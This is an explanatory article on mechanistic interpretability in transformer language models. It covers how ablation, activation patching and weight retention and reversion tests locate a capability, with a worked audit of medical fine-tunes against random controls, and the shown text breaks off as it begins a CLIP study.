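# Locating a capability in a language model: what tests on whole component families show and what a circuit explanation needs

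## What does it mean to say that a capability is located in part of a model?

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what such a network does by studying its internal parts, and many of their results are claims about location. They remove, copy or swap some part of a model, measure the effect on a behaviour, and report that factual recall, arithmetic or skill at medical questions is located there. They have to search for the skill because nobody chose where it would go. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people design the training procedure but do not specify what the model learns from it.

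Saying that a capability is "located in" part of a model can mean at least six different things, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. Knowing what a model's parts are and how they fit together helps to distinguish these claims.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The network then keeps a running list of numbers for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

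The rest of the network is a stack of layers, each made up of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Both take the current stream as input, compute something from it, and add the result back to the stream. A last step turns the stream's final state into a score for each possible next token.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side, and each head's basic function is to move information between tokens. In "The patient is allergic to penicillin, so the doctor prescribed", a head could carry information about penicillin forward to "prescribed", where the model has to predict what comes next. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands that position's list of numbers into a longer one (typically four times as long), applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result to the original length. Each entry in the longer list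 is a neuron.

A component family is all the parts of one kind in a model, such as every MLP layer. It is a very coarse unit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five fairly small models, each with between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP layers combined. The same models each had between 229,376 and 350,208 individual MLP neurons.

A claim about where a capability is located can concern a model's weights or its activations, and the answer can differ between the two. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the numbers the model computes anew for each input. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on narrower material, which changes its weights. The difference between the new weights and the old ones is called the update.

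### Why addition invites the question "which part did it?"

Leaving out the layer numbers, one layer does this to the stream z:

z′ = z + Attention(Norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′))

Norm rescales the list of numbers to a standard size. Because every step is an addition, the final state is the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention layers and MLP layers. The score of a candidate answer is a weighted sum of the entries in that final state, so it splits up the same way if we ignore the last rescaling. Suppose the right answer scores 5 points higher than the wrong one, with 0.2 points coming from the embedding, 1.3 from the attention layers and 3.5 from the MLP layers. The MLP layers directly add 70% of the difference, but this does not by itself show that 70% of the capability is located in them.

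The accounting is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because each part's output depends on everything that earlier parts added. Removing the head that carried "penicillin" forward may leave a later MLP layer with nothing to work on, so that most of the 3.5 disappears, even though the head's own share of the score was close to zero. The rescaling also makes the parts depend on one another, since changing any one of them alters the size of the whole stream and therefore what every later part receives. Elhage and colleagues mostly set this complication aside and treat it as a matter of scale. They also saw hints that certain heads and neurons clear space in the stream by adding the negative of what an earlier part put there, which would show up in the accounting as a large contribution.

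### Neurons, features and circuits

Studying the smallest units, single neurons, does not avoid the trouble, because a neuron often has no single meaning. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to both pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Such neurons are polysemantic. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more properties than they have neurons by giving each property an overlapping combination of neurons.

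This is why researchers talk about features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations, meaning a particular combination of their values, that stands for one recognisable property, such as "this passage mentions a blood thinner". In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case, in which two yes-or-no features share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first feature is on, and a negative h means the second is. This reading fails only when both are on at once, which hardly ever happens if both are rare. One number can therefore carry two rare features almost perfectly, if whatever reads it treats positive and negative values differently.

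A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, proposed to produce a behaviour. The components can be attention heads, whole MLP layers, neurons or features. The connections can skip layers, because what one component adds to the residual stream is available to every later component.

### Six claims in one phrase

Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model on medical text, and its accuracy on medical exam questions rises from 60% to 80%. (*Beyond Endpoint Gains*, discussed below, audits real models of this sort.) A researcher then runs some tests and reports that the medical skill is in the MLP layers. What might the researcher mean?

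The weakest reading is that the MLP layers are involved, meaning that disturbing their outputs changes the answers to medical questions. This is almost certainly true, and equally so of the attention layers, but some experiments show only this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. If the output shifts on average, they have shown that the patched components can shift it. They usually report that those components are *the* mechanism, which is a much stronger claim.

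Or the MLP layers might be partly sufficient, in which case giving the general model only the MLP share of the update should raise its score a good part of the way from 60% to 80%. A score of 74% would recover 14 of the 20 points, a fraction of 0.7. The attention layers would still have the general model's weights and still move information between tokens, so the result would show only what the new MLP weights can do within a whole working network.

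To test whether the MLP layers are necessary, the researcher starts from the fine-tuned model and undoes their share of the update. If they are necessary, the score should fall back towards 60%. Sufficiency and necessity don't imply each other. If fine-tuning taught the attention layers and the MLP layers two separate ways to reach the same answers, each would be sufficient and neither necessary. If it taught the attention layers to pick out the relevant symptoms and the MLP layers to name the disease, both would be necessary and neither would do much alone. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something like the second pattern in *Weight Patching*, which studied how a model of about 3 billion parameters follows the instruction to write in English capitals. Ablating a handful of attention heads (replacing their output with something uninformative) badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring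 those heads alone in the untuned model brought back only a little of it. These scores are averages over many answers, whereas strictly, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* explains, necessity concerns a specific input and means that the model's answer to it would have been different without the part.

Even so, the MLP layers might produce this result simply because they are big. In one pair of models in *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), a study of real medical fine-tuning, they held 87.4% of the weights under test. The next claim therefore makes two comparisons. The first is that the MLP layers recover clearly more of the 20 points than a random selection of equally many changed weights does. If the random selection also gets the model to 74%, the amount of update explains the result, and the weights' location in the MLP layers adds nothing to the explanation. The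 second comparison tests specificity. Removing the part should hurt performance on medical questions more than on law or geography questions.

Passing one half does not mean passing the other. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set that has the same number of components of each type, on the grounds that removing anything costs a network some capacity, and they test specificity separately. An early MLP layer that assembles word fragments into words would beat its random rival easily, and would be just as important for geography. (For a whole component family their control isn't available. Once the tested part includes every MLP layer, none are left to draw at random, so the comparison has to match the number of weights or the size of the update instead.)

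Fifth, the claim could be that the MLP layers are a minimal set. Every MLP layer, and perhaps every neuron in them, would then have to matter for medical questions, and I doubt anyone who says "it's in the MLPs" believes that.

A minimal set also may not be the only one. If a model has two separate routes to the same answers, each could be minimal, so showing that a set is unique requires ruling out the alternatives.

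The most demanding claim is that we know what the part does in the computation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish this from causal relevance and give a cautionary example from neuroscience. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird loses its song only temporarily. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so the immediate loss was a bad guide to what the region itself does.

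To claim that a component has a role, a researcher has to name the operation it performs and say what follows from it. In the medical model, for example, MLP layers in the middle of the stack might turn a list of symptoms into a disease, which later heads carry to the answer. If so, swapping the outputs of those layers between a measles case and a mumps case should swap the diagnoses without changing the age the model gives for each patient. The claim that "the MLP layers store medical knowledge" is much harder to test because it rules out so few results.

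### Where information is visible, where it is used, and where training wrote it

A researcher who knows which of the six claims they are testing can still look in the wrong place. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. If a probe can read the correct diagnosis from the stream at layer 12, the information is present there, but an earlier layer may have produced it, because whatever a part adds to the stream stays until another part removes it. The model also may not use the information. Hu and colleagues cite work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. They also cite a similar finding in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

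Failing to find a feature is also weak evidence that it is absent. In the case where two features share one number, Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout captures only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a nonlinear readout recovers both almost completely. To find out whether the model uses a diagnosis, a researcher has to change that diagnosis inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

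The part of a model that uses the information may still not be the part where training stored the skill. A part can matter a great deal during a run because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even if its own weights hold little of the skill. Sun and colleagues interpret their capital-letters result this way. The heads whose removal did so much damage seem to route the instruction, while a set of neurons in earlier layers look more like the source, because their fine-tuned weights restored far more of the behaviour in the untuned model. This reading is reasonable, and they found a broadly similar division of labour across six instruction-following tasks. But "source" here means the source of the difference between the tuned and untuned models. The method finds the weights that carry that difference, and it can't locate anything that both models already had.

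The general model could already answer 60% of the medical questions before fine-tuning, so whatever made that possible was already in its weights. The update accounts for the other 20 points. Some of that gain might come from new medical knowledge, and some from choosing better among exam options using knowledge the model already had. A researcher who traced the whole gain to the MLP share of the update would have located what fine-tuning changed, which could be a fairly small part of the model's medical skill.

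## How is a whole block tested, and what follows from the result?

A block is any large group of components or weights that researchers test together, such as every MLP layer or everything in layers 10 to 20. To test a block, they run the model on a set of prompts, change the block's activations or weights, run the model again and compare the scores. In an activation test, the weights stay the same, and so does everything the model computed before the altered part. Later parts recompute from the altered activations. In a weight test, researchers replace the block's weights with different values and leave all other weights unchanged, and the model recomputes every activation.

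### What to put in the block's place

Each layer adds a list of numbers to the residual stream, so leaving a layer out is the same as having it add zeros, which may be a very unusual output for that layer. Suppose a component outputs 9 on half of all prompts and 11 on the other half, and later layers add its output to a total. Only the difference between 9 and 11 carries information about the prompt. If a researcher replaces the output with zero (zero ablation), the total is off by 9 or 11, and the squared error averages 101. If they replace it with its mean, 10 (mean ablation), the total is always off by 1, so the squared error is 1. If they replace it with the component's output on another random prompt (resampling), the total is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, so the squared error averages 2. All three methods remove the same information, but zero ablation makes the component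 look about a hundred times as important as mean ablation does.

Each replacement value answers a question of its own:

| Replacement | What the ablated part now outputs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | What does the rest of the network do without this part, including any constant amount it always added? |
| Mean | Its average over many prompts | What if this part's output no longer depended on the prompt? |
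| Resampled | Its output on another, random prompt | What if this part responded to the wrong prompt? |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched prompt that differs in one respect | What does this part contribute about that one respect? |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well could the model do without this part's information about the prompt? |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can lower a model's performance. Deletion removes information that later layers needed, and spoofing gives them false information. If a researcher replaces a middle layer's output on a measles case with its output on a mumps case, the later layers lose the correct diagnosis and receive the wrong one. They also still receive information about the rash from other parts of the network, and the combination of mumps and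 that rash may never have come up in training. A test of importance should measure deletion, but spoofing inflates the result.

Their remedy is to search for the constant a* that leaves the ablated model closest to the full one:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the full model's output on prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E averages over the prompts of a task. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than a*. The average damage from a randomly drawn value is the average over the constants in its distribution, which can't be lower than the damage from the best of those constants. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

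One comparison of ablation methods used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and a task called indirect object identification. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component (an attention head or an MLP layer), the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of the damage under resampling and 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation. So close to nine tenths of a typical component's measured importance under zero ablation was harm done by the zeros. Replacing activations with counterfactual values gave a much closer result, with optimal ablation causing 88.9% as much damage, but this method needs a well-matched second prompt, and for many behaviours nobody knows how to write one.

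Optimal ablation can miss a component that has the same effect on every prompt in the task, though. The constant holds no information about the individual prompt, but Li and Janson fit it to the task, so it can hold anything the task's prompts have in common. In the Mary and John task, every answer is a name. If a component pushes the model towards names in general, a constant could do so equally well, and the test would not detect the component's contribution. Mean ablation has the same problem if the researcher takes the mean over the task's own prompts. Finding out why the model answers with a name at all requires a broader set of prompts or a different replacement.

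### Restoring and breaking

Patching takes its replacement values from a second run of the same model. The researcher chooses a clean prompt that produces the behaviour, such as "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted one that doesn't, such as "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations from both. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt with the block's clean activations to test whether the block can restore the answer "Rome". In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt with the block's corrupted activations to test whether this breaks the answer.

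Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat restoring as a test of sufficiency and breaking as a test of necessity, and they warn that the two aren't symmetric. They recommend both over plain ablation, because a well-chosen pair of prompts changes one thing and controls for the rest. But patching can only find parts whose output differs between the two prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", both answers are countries. Whatever makes the model answer with a country does the same thing in both runs, so copying it across changes nothing, however much the model depends on it. Swapping the English Colosseum prompt for an Italian one would pick out the parts that deal with language, and might miss the parts that retrieve the Colosseum's location.

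Heimersheim and Nanda use two tiny circuits to show how the two directions of activation patching can give different results. In each circuit, components A and B feed a third component, C, and only C affects the output directly.

In the first circuit, C works only if A and B are both right. In a corrupted run, restoring A or B alone doesn't bring the answer back, because the other is still wrong, but restoring C does. In a clean run, breaking any one of the three destroys the answer. Breaking components one at a time would therefore find all three, while restoring them one at a time would find only C.

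In the second case, C works if A *or* B is right, and the results are reversed. Restoring any one of the three components brings the answer back, but breaking only A or only B has no effect because C can still use the other. A researcher who only breaks components one at a time would therefore find C but miss A and B.

A null result does not show that a component lacks relevant information. In the AND circuit, restoring A changes nothing, even though A holds half of what C needs. This is a counterexample to a rule in *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for people outside the field. The rule is that if a patch from the source run leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

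### Why restoring a late part succeeds so easily

Their other example is a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a second-layer neuron responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". No other component affects the result. The corrupted prompts are random words.

The model fails if the researcher corrupts either word's embedding, the head or the neuron, so corruption identifies all four parts. Restoring one part at a time identifies only the neuron. Restoring just the head's clean output or just "Peace" doesn't help, because neither works without the other. But the neuron's clean activation comes from a run in which both words were present and the head was working, so copying it also copies the effect of those three parts. The test therefore credits the neuron alone for a result that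 depends on all four.

The same thing happens on a larger scale with whole blocks. Restoring the MLP outputs in the last third of a model also restores whatever information earlier attention layers moved into place for them. In the extreme case, restoring the entire stream after the last layer recovers 100% of any behaviour in any model, but shows nothing about where the behaviour comes from. Heimersheim and Nanda say that restoring finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points that all the relevant information has to pass through. In the Nobel example, it is enough to restore the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. If the researcher instead corrupts everything outside the circuit, the connection from the head to the neuron must also stay clean.

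### Keeping or undoing part of an update

Late blocks get less credit in weight tests. In a retention test, a researcher gives the general model only one block's share of the update, as in the medical example. A late block then gets its inputs from the old early layers, so the result can't include work done by updated ones. A reversion test undoes the block's share in the fully fine-tuned model.

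Write W₀ for the general model's weights and Δ for the update, and split the update into the part in block S and the part in the rest, S′, so that Δ = Δ(S) + Δ(S′). Let m be the score and G the full gain, m(W₀ + Δ) − m(W₀). The recovered fraction R is the share of the gain that the retention test reproduces, and the necessity N is the share that the reversion test destroys:

R(S) = [ m(W₀ + Δ(S)) − m(W₀) ] / G

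N(S) = [ m(W₀ + Δ) − m(W₀ + Δ − Δ(S)) ] / G

The two are closely related. Taking Δ(S) away from the whole update leaves Δ(S′), so the model in the last term is W₀ + Δ(S′). That is exactly the model a researcher gets by keeping S′ alone. Its score is m(W₀) + R(S′)·G, by the definition of R, while the full model's score is m(W₀) + G. Subtracting and dividing by G gives

N(S) = 1 − R(S′)

Undoing the MLP update and keeping only the attention update are two descriptions of one set of weights. So a paper that reports both hasn't tested the MLP layers in two independent ways. Subtracting R(S) from both sides gives

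N(S) − R(S) = 1 − R(S) − R(S′)

Swapping S and S′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the gap between necessity and recovered fraction, called the interaction, is the same for both halves. The interaction is zero when the two recovered fractions add up to 1, negative when they overlap, and positive when each half depends on the other.

Take the medical model again, whose score rises from 60% to 80%, and suppose the update consists of an attention part and an MLP part. Here are two ways the tests could turn out:

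| | Redundant halves | Jointly needed halves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep attention update only | 72% (R = 0.6) | 62% (R = 0.1) |
| Keep MLP update only | 76% (R = 0.8) | 64% (R = 0.2) |
| Undo attention update | 76% (N = 0.2) | 64% (N = 0.8) |
| Undo MLP update | 72% (N = 0.4) | 62% (N = 0.9) |
| Interaction | −0.4 | +0.7 |

A single percentage can describe how much of the gain is "in" a block only if the interaction is close to zero. When the halves are redundant, a researcher who ran only the MLP retention test might report that 80% of the gain is in the MLP layers, but reverting those layers removes 8 of the 20 points, or 40%. When the halves are jointly needed, retaining either block alone preserves little of the gain, but reverting one block removes 80% of it and reverting the other removes 90%, for a total of 170%.

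The identity also provides a check on the experiment. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* ran both kinds of test on two pairs of models. In the pair from Google's Gemma family, keeping only the MLP update recovered 0.699 of the medical gain, and so did undoing only the attention update, as the identity requires. In the other pair, which starts from a Qwen model, the same two tests gave 1.024 and 0.756. These results should also match, but they differ by about 22 questions out of 1,810, and the paper doesn't explain why. One possible cause is that the two runs differed in weights outside both blocks, since the identity holds only if S and S′ cover everything that changes. The gap leaves it quite uncertain whether the attention update is necessary in that pair.

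### A negative interaction doesn't prove there are two routes

The sign of the interaction depends on how the researcher scores the model's output as well as on the circuit, so it does not by itself show how the components are connected. In the AND and OR circuits, the sign does match the connections, with a positive interaction for steps that are all needed and a negative one for two separate routes. In the AND circuit, A has a recovered fraction of 0 and a necessity of 1, which gives an interaction of +1. In the OR circuit, A has a recovered fraction of 1 and a necessity of 0, which gives −1.

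Suppose two blocks each add exactly 2 to the gap between the raw scores (logits) of the right and wrong answers, whatever the other block does. Measured in logits, each block recovers half of the gain and the interaction is zero. The result changes if we measure the probability of the right answer, with only two answers to choose from. If the gap starts at −4, the probability goes from 1.8% to 11.9% with one block and to 50% with both. Each block alone recovers 0.21 of the gain, so the interaction is +0.58. If the gap starts at 0, the probability goes from 50% to 88.1% with one block and to 98.2% with both. Each block alone then recovers 0.79 of the gain, so the interaction is −0.58. The same blocks therefore look jointly needed on hard questions and redundant on easy ones.

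Something similar happens in real models. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* added half of every weight change to the general Gemma model, in both attention and MLP layers, and the model reached 0.863 of the medical gain. If that half is S and the identical other half is S′, their interaction is roughly −0.75. This is because the first half of the update produces most of the improvement, not because the halves are two separate routes to the answer.

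For this reason, it helps to compute the interaction on a score that is roughly a sum of the components' contributions. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, the gap between the right and wrong answers' logits, because components add to it almost directly. They dislike accuracy for exploratory work because it changes only when an answer crosses a threshold, and all of the change is then attributed to whichever component happened to push it across. The logit difference can also mislead. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

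### Why the identity fails for activations

For activations, breaking a block is usually not the same as restoring everything else. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later MLP layer reads the head's output and adds the same amount again. The clean run then scores 2 and the corrupted run scores 0. Breaking the head in the clean run makes the MLP layer add 0 as well, so the score drops to 0 and the head's necessity is 1. Restoring only the MLP layer in the corrupted run gives a score of 1, a recovered fraction of 0.5. If the two interventions were equivalent, that fraction would be 0.

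The restoring experiment holds the MLP layer at its clean value, while the experiment that breaks the head lets the layer change in response. Weights stay at whatever values the researcher sets, and a complete list of them determines what the model does on every prompt. The researcher could make the identity hold by also freezing the MLP layer at its clean value while breaking the head. The score would then be 1 and the head's necessity 0.5, but the test would leave out the head's effects through the MLP layer.

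The identity has one exact version for activations. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares a single component with its bypass, which is everything that reaches the same point in the stream without going through that component. For a head, the bypass is the stream that enters its layer plus the output of the layer's other heads. Breaking the head in a clean run and restoring the whole bypass in a corrupted run both give the later layers a clean bypass and a corrupted head output, so the identity holds between a head and its bypass. It doesn't carry over to "all attention layers" and "all MLP layers", because those alternate through the network and neither is the other's bypass.

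Vaidvanathan and colleagues go on to prove that the effect of breaking a component equals the effect of restoring it plus an interaction:

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, part restored) − Y(clean, part broken) + Y(corrupted)

Y is the score of each run. Dividing the difference by the total effect, Y(clean) − Y(corrupted), gives N − R for the component. The difference can be very large. In the Mary and John task, restoring one GPT-2 small head that helps copy the right name to the output raised the logit difference by 2.575, while breaking it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. Most studies now rank components by the effect of breaking them. This head ranked twelfth by that measure but first by the effect of restoring it.

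The size of the interaction depends partly on the prompts. If δ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, β the change in its bypass, and H the average curvature of the score as a function of the stream, then the interaction equals δᵀHβ. It is zero if either change is zero or if the later layers respond linearly. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differ by one word, which changes from singular to plural. On the Mary and John task with new, unrepeated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. So if restoring and breaking give the same answer, it may be because the prompts were nearly the same.

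The mathematics also gives reason to doubt a popular check on such methods, which is to run them on small artificial transformers compiled from known programs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. A method could therefore do very well on compiled transformers and still fail on a trained model.

Positive interactions don't always mean an AND circuit, either. In the same GPT-2 experiments, two heads that push the model towards the wrong name also had positive interactions, because other parts partly counteract them when the prompt is clean. An interaction shows that a component's effect depends on the rest of the network, but finding out how takes further experiments.

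### Does a patching effect prove necessity?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), argues against calling patched components "the mechanism". It bases this argument on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question, from lowest to highest: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether the outcome would have been different in a particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't settle a question on a higher one.

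Patching sits on the middle rung because it measures an average shift over many prompts. Calling the patched components "the mechanism" also implies that they were necessary for particular answers and that no other set could produce the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues say the experiment shows neither. They also checked 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence, though that count depends on how strictly one interprets verbs such as "encodes".

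Sufficiency doesn't imply necessity, as the OR circuit shows. An average shift in the output after patching also doesn't necessarily mean that S is sufficient for the behaviour, because a patch that moves accuracy from 60% to 61% counts as a shift. To call a block sufficient, a researcher needs a recovered fraction close to 1.

Joshi and colleagues' claim about necessity is harder to accept as it stands. In medicine, a question about a single case can't be answered, because nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it. But a researcher can run the same prompt through the same language model weights with and without S and compare the probabilities. Their condition for necessity, with S set to zero, is an ordinary zero ablation on one prompt. Researchers already collect results like this. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small did less harm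 than ablating only the 26 heads of a published circuit, and that this was true on 860 of 1,000 individual prompt pairs.

The experiment doesn't define "without S", so the researcher has to choose zeros, a mean or a matched prompt as the replacement, and decide whether later parts may recompute or must stay frozen. Joshi and colleagues ask for a model of what is held fixed, and they list when patching amounts to a true counterfactual as an open problem. But once the researcher has stated those choices, the answer for a given prompt is a measurement. Joshi and colleagues also advise running both directions, following Heimersheim and Nanda. That advice makes more sense on this reading than on their own, because there would be little point in breaking a block if we could learn nothing about necessity from it.

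It is still right to insist on testing single prompts, because an average can hide changes that cancel out. If undoing the attention update lowers the medical score by 4 points, the model might have lost 4 correct answers in every 100, or it might have lost 10 and gained 6. In the second case, the update was necessary for 10 correct answers, more than twice as many as the average suggests. The average change can even be zero when the block affects many answers. If nothing changes on a single prompt, the block may still have been involved, because another part of the model may have compensated for its removal.

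Neither direction of patching can establish whether a capability depends on a single route through the model. Suppose a block S has a recovered fraction of 1 in the retention test and a necessity of 1 in the reversion test. By the identity, the rest of the update recovers nothing on its own, so no second route lies wholly outside S. S could still contain several routes, especially if it includes every MLP layer in the model.

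## What have tests of whole component families found?

The invented medical model of the earlier sections has two real counterparts, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-o1. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* examined which parts of their fine-tuning updates accounted for the medical gain. Other teams had fine-tuned MedGemma from Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, and HuatuoGPT-o1 from Qwen2.5, with 7 billion. All four models answered the same 1,810 multiple-choice questions, about 70% of them from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

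Fine-tuning raised Gemma's score from 49.8% to 58.2% (153 more correct answers) and Qwen's from 64.8% to 69.3% (82 more). Each recovered fraction in the audit is a share of one of these two gains, so a difference of 0.1 in the Qwen pair is only about eight questions.

The audit covered the attention and MLP matrices in the language part of each model. Adding all their changes to the general model recovered 0.974 of the gain in Gemma and 1.183 in Qwen, where the rebuilt model got 15 more questions right than the released specialist. The changes that the audit omitted, such as those to the embeddings, may slightly lower the score on this exam. The difference could also be luck, since the 95% confidence interval for Qwen, 0.962 to 1.547, includes 1.

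The next step was to test the two component families separately, alongside matched random controls:

| Test | Gemma pair | Qwen pair |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole attention and MLP update | 0.974 | 1.183 |
| Keep the MLP update only | 0.699 | 1.024 |
| Random control with as many weights as the MLP update | 0.814 | 1.115 |
| Random control with as much energy | 0.563 | 1.098 |
| Random control with as many matrices | 0.437 | 0.680 |
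| Undo the attention update | 0.699 | 0.756 |
| Undo the MLP update | 0.359 | 0.293 |

Energy is the sum of the squared weight changes. Each control figure is an average over ten random selections from the same update. Without the three control rows, a reader would probably conclude that most of Gemma's medical gain, and all of Qwen's, is in the MLP layers.

### What each random control can rule out

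In the Gemma pair, the MLP layers hold 43% of the matrices, 83.3% of the weights and 65.0% of the energy. Each control holds a different one of these quantities fixed and so tests a different rival explanation.

Matching the number of matrices tests whether any 102 of the 238 matrices would have done as well. The MLP update does much better than this control in both pairs. But MLP matrices are much bigger than attention matrices, so a random draw of 102 holds, on average, only about half as many weights as the MLP layers. The MLP update's advantage may therefore come entirely from size.

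Matching the number of weights tests whether any equally large selection of changed weights would work as well as the MLP layers. In both pairs, such a selection did slightly better, by about 18 questions in Gemma and 7 in Qwen.

Matching the energy tests whether any change of the same size would be enough. In Gemma, the MLP layers beat this control by about 21 questions, but the control's ten draws had a standard deviation of 0.100 (15 questions), so some of them probably came close to the MLP layers. In Qwen, all ten draws beat the MLP layers.

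The two controls give different results for Gemma because fine-tuning changed its attention weights more per weight than its MLP weights. Attention has 16.7% of the weights but 35.0% of the energy. A random draw with as many weights as the MLP layers will therefore tend to have more energy than they do, roughly 83% of the total against 65%. A draw with equal energy will tend to have fewer weights, roughly 65% against 83%. The MLP layers did worse than the control with more energy and better than the one with fewer weights, so we can't tell from either result whether their location matters. A control that matched both quantities might show this, but the audit didn't include one. In Qwen, the MLP layers have 87.4% of the weights and 87.8% of the energy, so the two controls are nearly the same experiment and give the same result.

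Even a perfect match on both would have limited meaning for a block this big, because two selections that each hold 87.4% of the weights must have at least 74.8% of all the weights in common. The random control in the Qwen pair is itself mostly MLP weights, so it can't show that the medical gain would survive elsewhere. It compares leaving out the entire attention update with leaving out a random eighth of the whole update. Leaving out attention was slightly worse, which makes sense given that Qwen's attention update, with 12.6% of the weights, recovered 0.341 of the gain alone.

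Energy is also a doubtful measure of how much of an update a model has received. When the audit added half of every weight change to Gemma, it recovered 0.863 of the gain. Halving each change divides its square by four, so that model had only a quarter of the energy. It still recovered far more of the gain than the random selections with 65% of the energy, and more than the MLP layers at full strength. Applying the whole update at reduced strength seems to work better than applying part of it at full strength. Strength also matters within the MLP layers, whose update recovered 0.797 of Gemma's gain at 80% strength and 0.699 at full strength.

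One block beat both its weight-matched and its energy-matched control in both pairs, but it isn't a component family. It combines all the attention matrices with the MLP matrices that compress the neuron activations back to the stream's length. In Qwen it recovered 0.841, while the best of its twenty random controls reached 0.817. In Gemma the margin was smaller, with 0.510 against control averages of 0.417 and 0.416. The block that recovers the most is not the one that recovers the most for its size, and a researcher who ranks blocks by total recovery will nearly always pick the MLP layers.

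The audit also ranked single MLP neurons in Gemma by a rough measure of importance based on their activity and output weights. Of the top 100 neurons for medical questions, 88 were also in the top 100 for the non-medical questions where MedGemma had got worse. Only 35 were among the 100 whose activity fine-tuning had changed most. These are correlations on 64 prompts per group, with no ablation, but they show no sign of a small set of medical neurons within the larger block.

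### Undoing the same updates

In the reversion tests, undoing the MLP update reduced medical performance more than undoing the attention update did in both pairs. It also restored much of what the specialists had lost on other subjects, but the drop in medical performance makes it a poor way to repair them.

The identity between keeping and undoing holds for Gemma, so these rows add no new information about its MLP layers, but they do show how the two halves interact. The halves recover 0.699 and 0.359 separately, which sums to 1.058, and 0.974 when combined. The difference is an overlap of about 13 questions, so the two effects are close to additive.

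Qwen's results contain two more mismatches besides the 22-question one noted in the previous section. Keeping attention gave 0.341, while undoing the MLP update gave 0.293. Keeping only the compressing matrices gave 0.512, while undoing everything else gave 0.317. The reversion test is again lower, by 4 and 16 questions, and neither the main text nor the appendix explains why. The reversion runs may have started from the released specialist, which scores 15 questions below the rebuilt model. That would lower their scores by roughly the right amount, although the audit's own formula starts them from the rebuilt model.

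The discrepancy matters because it changes the sign of the interaction. According to the retention tests, Qwen's two halves add up to 1.365, against 1.183 for the whole, so they overlap. According to the reversion tests, they add up to 1.049, less than the whole, so each half partly depends on the other. We can't tell from this pair which is true until someone reruns the experiment.

Only three results hold in both pairs. The MLP update alone produces part of the capability, undoing it reduces the capability more than undoing the attention update does, and a random selection of the same number of weights does at least as well as the MLP update.

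### A block that beat its random controls

In a second study, *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) ran the same two tests on a different kind of model and got a more favourable result for their block. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by finding the caption that fits it best. They trained only the last six layers of the part that reads images, which is itself a transformer. The five tasks were recognising patterns in artificial financial charts, identifying aircraft types, sorting satellite photographs by land use, and naming flowers, which counted as two tasks because it was done with two sizes of model.

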